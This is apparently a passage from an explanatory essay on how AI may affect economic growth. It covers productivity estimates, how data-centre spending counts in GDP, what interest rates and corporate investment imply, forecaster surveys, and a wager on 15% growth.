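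Goldman Sachs found no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the economy but a gain of about 30% in two specific uses (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman finds 'no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity'*). Both can be true because a 30% gain in uses that made up, for example, 2% of all work would raise total output by only about 0.6%, which would be too small to see in the quarterly figures.

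The largest estimate comes from the stock market. Alex Blumenfeld, Jonathon Hazell and two other economists examined companies such as eBay and Airbnb, which depend on software engineers but don't sell software. They measured how closely each company's shares follow an index of AI stocks, and whether the link is stronger at companies that spend more on software engineers' pay. Mukherjee reports in *The AI productivity boom has begun* that, by their estimate, AI raised the market's valuation of software engineering between November 2022 and December 2025 by the same amount as a permanent 32.6% gain in productivity would.

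Software is about 2% of the economy, so a 32.6% gain would raise GDP by roughly 0.65%, almost exactly what Acemoglu projected for all tasks over ten years. But share prices include profits that investors expect later, so the 32.6% could be right even if programmers had produced nothing extra by the end of 2025. It could also be wrong if investors were too hopeful.

In the BLS release, labour's share of business output fell to 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. That does look like an effect of automation, but the share was already in long-term decline, so one quarter's record low adds little evidence.

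This evidence doesn't help much in judging the longer projections. The economist Doug Elmendorf, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, told the Harvard Gazette (*Why AI hasn't triggered mass layoffs — yet*, 2026) that AI's effects on the labour market so far have "very little predictive power" for the next five to fifteen years. He, Karen Dynan and Louise Sheiner have written four scenarios, ranging from a moderate rise in GDP with few job losses to much faster growth with persistently high unemployment, but declined to say which is most likely.

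### How spending on data centres enters GDP

AI also affects GDP in a way that has nothing to do with whether it is useful. Statisticians add up spending:

*GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports*

A new data centre counts as investment. The GDP formula subtracts imports because GDP covers only what the country produces, and the other items include goods bought from abroad.

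Suppose a cloud company in a country with a GDP of $1,000 billion spends $11 billion on AI in a year. It pays $3 billion to local builders and suppliers of power and cooling equipment, $7 billion for imported servers, and $1 billion for locally made AI software and services that statisticians record as investment. Investment rises by $11 billion, imports by $7 billion and GDP by $4 billion, or 0.4%.

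The dispute over 2025 is largely about which of these numbers to use. Jason Furman of Harvard estimated that spending on data centres and related investment accounted for roughly 90% of US growth in the first half of the year. That share seems to correspond to the full $11 billion. Economists at Goldman Sachs argued that imports cancelled AI investment entirely, which is like counting the $7 billion of servers and then subtracting the same $7 billion as imports. Morningstar estimated a contribution of 0.4 percentage points of growth, using a method similar to the one that gives $4 billion. It objects that the Goldman calculation leaves out buildings, other equipment, and the AI services that count as investment.

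That objection is sound, since GDP includes all three by definition. Another estimate agrees with Morningstar's. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) cites an estimate by the forecasting firm Pantheon Macroeconomics that AI investment produced about a fifth of the 2.2% growth in the year to the fourth quarter of 2025, or 0.44 percentage points. Morningstar thinks the true contribution was 0.6 points because BEA undercounts investment in IT equipment, but this is harder to check.

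The boom has since grown. In the third quarter of 2026, business investment rose at an annual rate of 12.7% and investment in computers at 37.4%, according to BEA's first estimate, reported in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey 2026). Chip imports surged at the same time. BEA's measure of private demand, which includes spending on imported equipment, grew by 5.8%, well above GDP growth of 4.3%.

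Only a rise in investment adds to growth. The next table continues the example for three years. The company spends $11 billion in each of the first two years and nothing in the third, and everything else stays the same. In the last two columns, AI also makes the rest of the economy 1% more productive in year two and another 1% in year three.

| Year | AI spending | GDP if AI is no use | Growth | GDP if AI is useful | Growth |
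|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $11 billion | $1,004 billion | 0.4% | $1,004 billion | 0.4% |
| 2 | $11 billion | $1,004 billion | 0% | $1,014 billion | 1.0% |
| 3 | none | $1,000 billion | −0.4% | $1,020 billion | 0.6% |

GDP in the first year does not show whether a new data centre is useful. Even a useless one raises output per hour if its builders would otherwise have spent the same hours on something that added less to GDP. The difference appears when investment levels off, which has not yet happened in the United States.

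Wachter and Wachter list capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle of $381 billion in 2025, a forecast $755 billion in 2026 and an estimated $1,090 billion in 2027. The annual increase equals 1.2% of US GDP in 2026 and 1.0% in 2027, before subtracting imports and spending abroad. The contribution to growth therefore shrinks in 2027 even though spending rises by 44%. If spending then stayed at $1,090 billion, it would add nothing further to growth.

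The example also assumes that the builders would otherwise have been idle. Rainey reports that residential investment fell by 3.3% in the third quarter as data centres displaced home building. Morningstar raises the broader possibility that the central bank responds to AI spending by keeping interest rates higher, and other spending falls by as much as AI spending rises. AI would then affect interest rates but have little effect on growth until it began to raise productivity.

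### What interest rates would show

GDP and productivity figures can record faster growth only once it has happened. Interest rates depend on what people expect, so they might reveal it earlier. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed this test in 2023. Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years has little reason to save today and good reason to borrow. If many people think this way, lenders become scarce and the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) goes up. People who expect AI to kill everyone have no reason to save either, so rates should rise in that case as well. The standard formula is

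*real interest rate ≈ impatience + preference for steady consumption × expected growth in consumption per person*

Korinek and Suh's formula for growth after full automation is the same equation rearranged. With their parameter values, an economy growing by 18% a year would have a real interest rate of 40%.

The table shows how much a chance of explosive growth should move interest rates. In this example, impatience is 1%, the preference for steady consumption is 1, and consumption per person normally grows by 2% a year, but people think there is some chance that growth will jump to 30% in five years and stay there. The right-hand column gives the yearly return on a safe ten-year bond.

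| Chance of explosive growth in five years | Ten-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.8% |
| 25% | 5.0% |
| 50% | 7.6% |
| Certain | 16.3% |

A small chance of explosive growth has little effect on interest rates because a safe bond is most valuable to its owner if growth stays ordinary, and its price mostly reflects that case. A 10% chance adds 0.8 percentage points, well within the range that rates can move for other reasons. The test can detect a widespread and confident expectation of explosive growth, but it can't distinguish a 10% chance from none.

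The yield on ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds rose from about −1% at the end of 2021 to about 1.5% a year later. From then until the end of 2025 it was mostly between 1% and 2.5%. Most of the rise came before ChatGPT was released, while the Federal Reserve was raising rates to bring down inflation. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded in 2023 that markets did not expect transformative AI within thirty years.

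Borrowing costs have risen again in 2026. Wall Street economists expect mortgage rates near 7% next year and two or three more increases by the Federal Reserve within four months, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades* (2026). But consumer prices in October were 3.8% higher than a year earlier, Brown reports, so part of what lenders charge is compensation for inflation. The government borrows more cheaply than homeowners do, and lenders expect inflation of at least 2%, so the safe real rate is somewhere below 5%. On the numbers in the table, bond buyers as a group can't put the chance of explosive growth within five years much above one in four. They probably put it far lower, but the formula is too crude to show how much lower, because even with no AI it gives a rate of 3%, which is more than these bonds have usually paid.

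Interest rates can be low even if investors think AI could bring large gains. In Wachter and Wachter's model, investors do not know whether or when those gains will come, which makes safe bonds more attractive. The safe rate rises by only about half a percentage point, while the extra return investors demand for holding shares rises by about three points. Workers who fear being replaced by machines also have a reason to save more, which pushes rates down. Central banks and pension funds buy bonds for reasons unrelated to growth.

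Rates can also rise when nobody expects to be richer, because governments run larger deficits, inflation persists, or companies borrow to build data centres. A sharp rise in real rates would therefore be ambiguous evidence that investors expect explosive growth. The absence of a rise is clearer evidence that most investors are not confident of it, since it is hard to see how rates could otherwise stay this low. Bond prices move on the day investors change their minds, so the test is fast, but how useful that is depends on whether bond investors know anything about AI that economists don't.

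### Inferring growth from what companies invest

Companies that build data centres may know more about AI's prospects, and they are risking far more money. Wachter and Wachter, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania and an investor at Point72, ask how productive AI would have to become to justify the spending. They assume that firms invest until the last dollar just earns its cost. In their model, the best amount of capital for the AI sector is proportional to the sector's productivity, so a jump in the capital that firms want implies that they expect productivity to jump too.

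Suppose the sector's equipment is worth $100 and loses 28% of its value a year. Firms normally spend $28 a year to replace it. If productivity rises 2.7-fold, they want $270 of equipment. Getting there in one year costs $170 plus the usual $28, or $198, about seven times normal spending. The five companies' spending rises by the same factor, from $155 billion in 2022 to the estimated $1,090 billion in 2027, and 2.7 is the size of the jump that Wachter and Wachter infer. (The 28% is chosen here to make the example work.)

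They call such a jump a boom and assume a 50% chance of another boom of the same size in each of two later years, which gives three scenarios for 2030.

| Scenario | Further booms | Chance | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI's share of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| Transformative | One | 50% | about 20% | about 19% |
| Singularity | Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

The top and bottom results come from the paper. The chances and the middle row come from applying the same 2.7-fold jump to an AI sector that starts at 3.1% of GDP, which reproduces the paper's other figures. The 58 needs some caution because the paper's introduction puts the gain in the most extreme case at about 40 points. The paper uses share prices to estimate a 4% chance of a new boom each year after 2030, and its long-run growth rate averages about 7% a year, with very wide uncertainty.

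The probability-weighted average of the scenarios is about 26% of extra GDP by 2030, not far below the 32.4% in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues. Even the moderate case is several times what Acemoglu expects over a decade.

The inference depends on the firms' judgement, and firms have misjudged before. Telecoms investment in the late 1990s peaked at about 1.5% of GDP, compared with the 2.4% that Wachter and Wachter forecast for AI in 2026. In 1999 the same reasoning would have predicted a telecoms boom, but within three years several of the biggest spenders were bankrupt. A company may also invest to avoid losing customers to a rival, which can be rational for each company even if the industry as a whole earns too little to repay the spending.

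Some of the spending also reflects higher prices. Wachter and Wachter treat their dollar figures as quantities of equipment, but Carollo and colleagues report that prices of memory chips and other data-centre inputs have climbed. No company has issued formal guidance for 2027. The table also adds AI's output to the rest of the economy's at unchanged prices, even when AI's output has grown twentyfold. If customers valued each additional unit less and less, AI's share would end up much smaller. Wachter and Wachter accept that this could happen, but allow for it only through the chance that no further boom arrives.

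The result is best read as what the largest technology companies must believe if they are investing sensibly. Companies report capital spending every quarter, so a loss of confidence would show up quickly. It will take longer to learn whether the belief was right, because that depends on whether revenue covers the cost of the 2026 and 2027 equipment in the few years before the chips wear out.

### What economists and other forecasters expect

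Between October 2025 and February 2026, Ezra Karger and colleagues asked four groups for forecasts. Each respondent assigned probabilities to three scenarios of AI progress for 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarises the results.

In the moderate scenario, AI can run semi-autonomous research laboratories and finish coding tasks that take a person five days, and robots can do basic household chores. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms all software engineers, runs businesses as well as a very capable chief executive, and controls robots that do nearly all household and factory work faster than people. The slow scenario involves less progress than either.

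| Group | Number asked | Chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 61% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 52 | 62% |
| Forecasters with an excellent record | 38 | 55% |
| General public | 401 | 59% |

The economists gave the moderate scenario a 47% probability and the rapid one 14%, leaving 39% for the slow one. They are hardly more sceptical about AI than the AI experts, but their median forecast for US GDP growth is 2.5% a year, and only 3.5% if progress is rapid. The faster rate would make GDP $54.7 trillion in 2050 instead of $43.7 trillion. Productivity would differ somewhat more than GDP, because the economists expect 55% of adults to be working or looking for work by then in the rapid scenario, and 58% otherwise.

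The 3.5% forecast is far below what models of full automation produce. The scenario's machines do nearly all factory and household work and also run companies, which is close to the conditions under which Korinek and Suh get 18%. Some economists justified their low numbers by the decades that earlier technologies took to raise productivity, or by shortages of power and chips. Others mentioned ageing populations and wars. Several doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, since none has. But the scenario already assumes that the technology works, so most of these reasons concern delay, which is a weaker argument for 2050 than for 2030. The respondents' 80% range for growth in 2050 under rapid progress was wide, from 1.0% to 7.0%.

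A survey can detect a change in expert opinion within months, and this one ended before most of this year's AI models appeared. By early 2031, economists will also be able to check its forecasts by seeing which scenario came closest and whether growth was near 2.5%, though a single year's growth will be a poor test of forecasts that differ by one percentage point.

Wall Street's shorter-term forecasts, from JPMorgan, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and others, put growth in 2027 at 1.9% to 2.5%, after an expected 2.6% in 2026, The Business Times reports. The banks expect slower growth because they expect AI investment to rise by less, as in the arithmetic above. David Mericle of Goldman Sachs does not expect AI to displace workers faster until at least 2028. JPMorgan's economists compare the economy to an aircraft flying on one engine but expect only a mild slowdown in AI spending. Bank of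 America sees a risk that investment keeps growing at double-digit rates, with higher inflation, and an opposite risk that it collapses, hurting share prices and jobs.

These are forecasts of demand, so a 2027 result within their range would be weak evidence about AI's long-run effect. An unexpected fall in investment would be better evidence about whether the companies' spending is paying off.

The economist Gad Levanon is more optimistic and expects growth of 3–4% a year through 2031 if there is no recession, because he thinks better AI will prompt a second wave of investment in products such as digital tutors and driverless trucks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026).

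### A wager on 15% growth

The same article describes a bet on much faster growth, using the economist Arnold Kling's summary of its terms. The economist Benjamin Moll will pay the other side $80,000 if US real GDP per person rises by at least 15% in one year, measured from its previous peak, by the end of 2033, and he will receive $20,000 if it doesn't. The philosopher Will MacAskill and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel are betting that it will, and the economist Robin Hanson is on Moll's side.

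The clause about the previous peak excludes recoveries. If output per person fell from 100 to 90 in a crisis and then rebounded to 103.5 within a year, it would have risen by 15% but would be only 3.5% above the peak.

At four to one, the bet breaks even for both sides if the chance of such a year is 20%, assuming a dollar is worth the same to them whether or not it happens. But someone who wins because the economy is exploding may already be rich and have little use for another $80,000. If money were worth half as much to both sides in that world, the bet would break even at a chance of one third. The odds therefore mark a boundary between the two sides' beliefs somewhere above 20%, but they don't show how far either side is from it.

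Most economists in the survey would presumably side with Moll. They gave rapid progress a 14% chance, and even if it happened, the upper end of their range for growth was 7%. In the period covered by official data, annual US growth has exceeded 15% only during mobilisation for the Second World War, when many workers were idle and the government placed large orders with factories.

Unlike the other evidence, the bet tests explosive growth directly, and it doesn't depend on anyone's method for attributing growth to AI. It can't measure smaller effects, since Moll would win even if growth were an extraordinary 5% a year for the whole period. Several more years of ordinary growth wouldn't settle the bet early. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, growth rises from about 2% to 15.4% in three and a half years, so an economy still growing normally at the end of 2029 would have time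 to reach the threshold.
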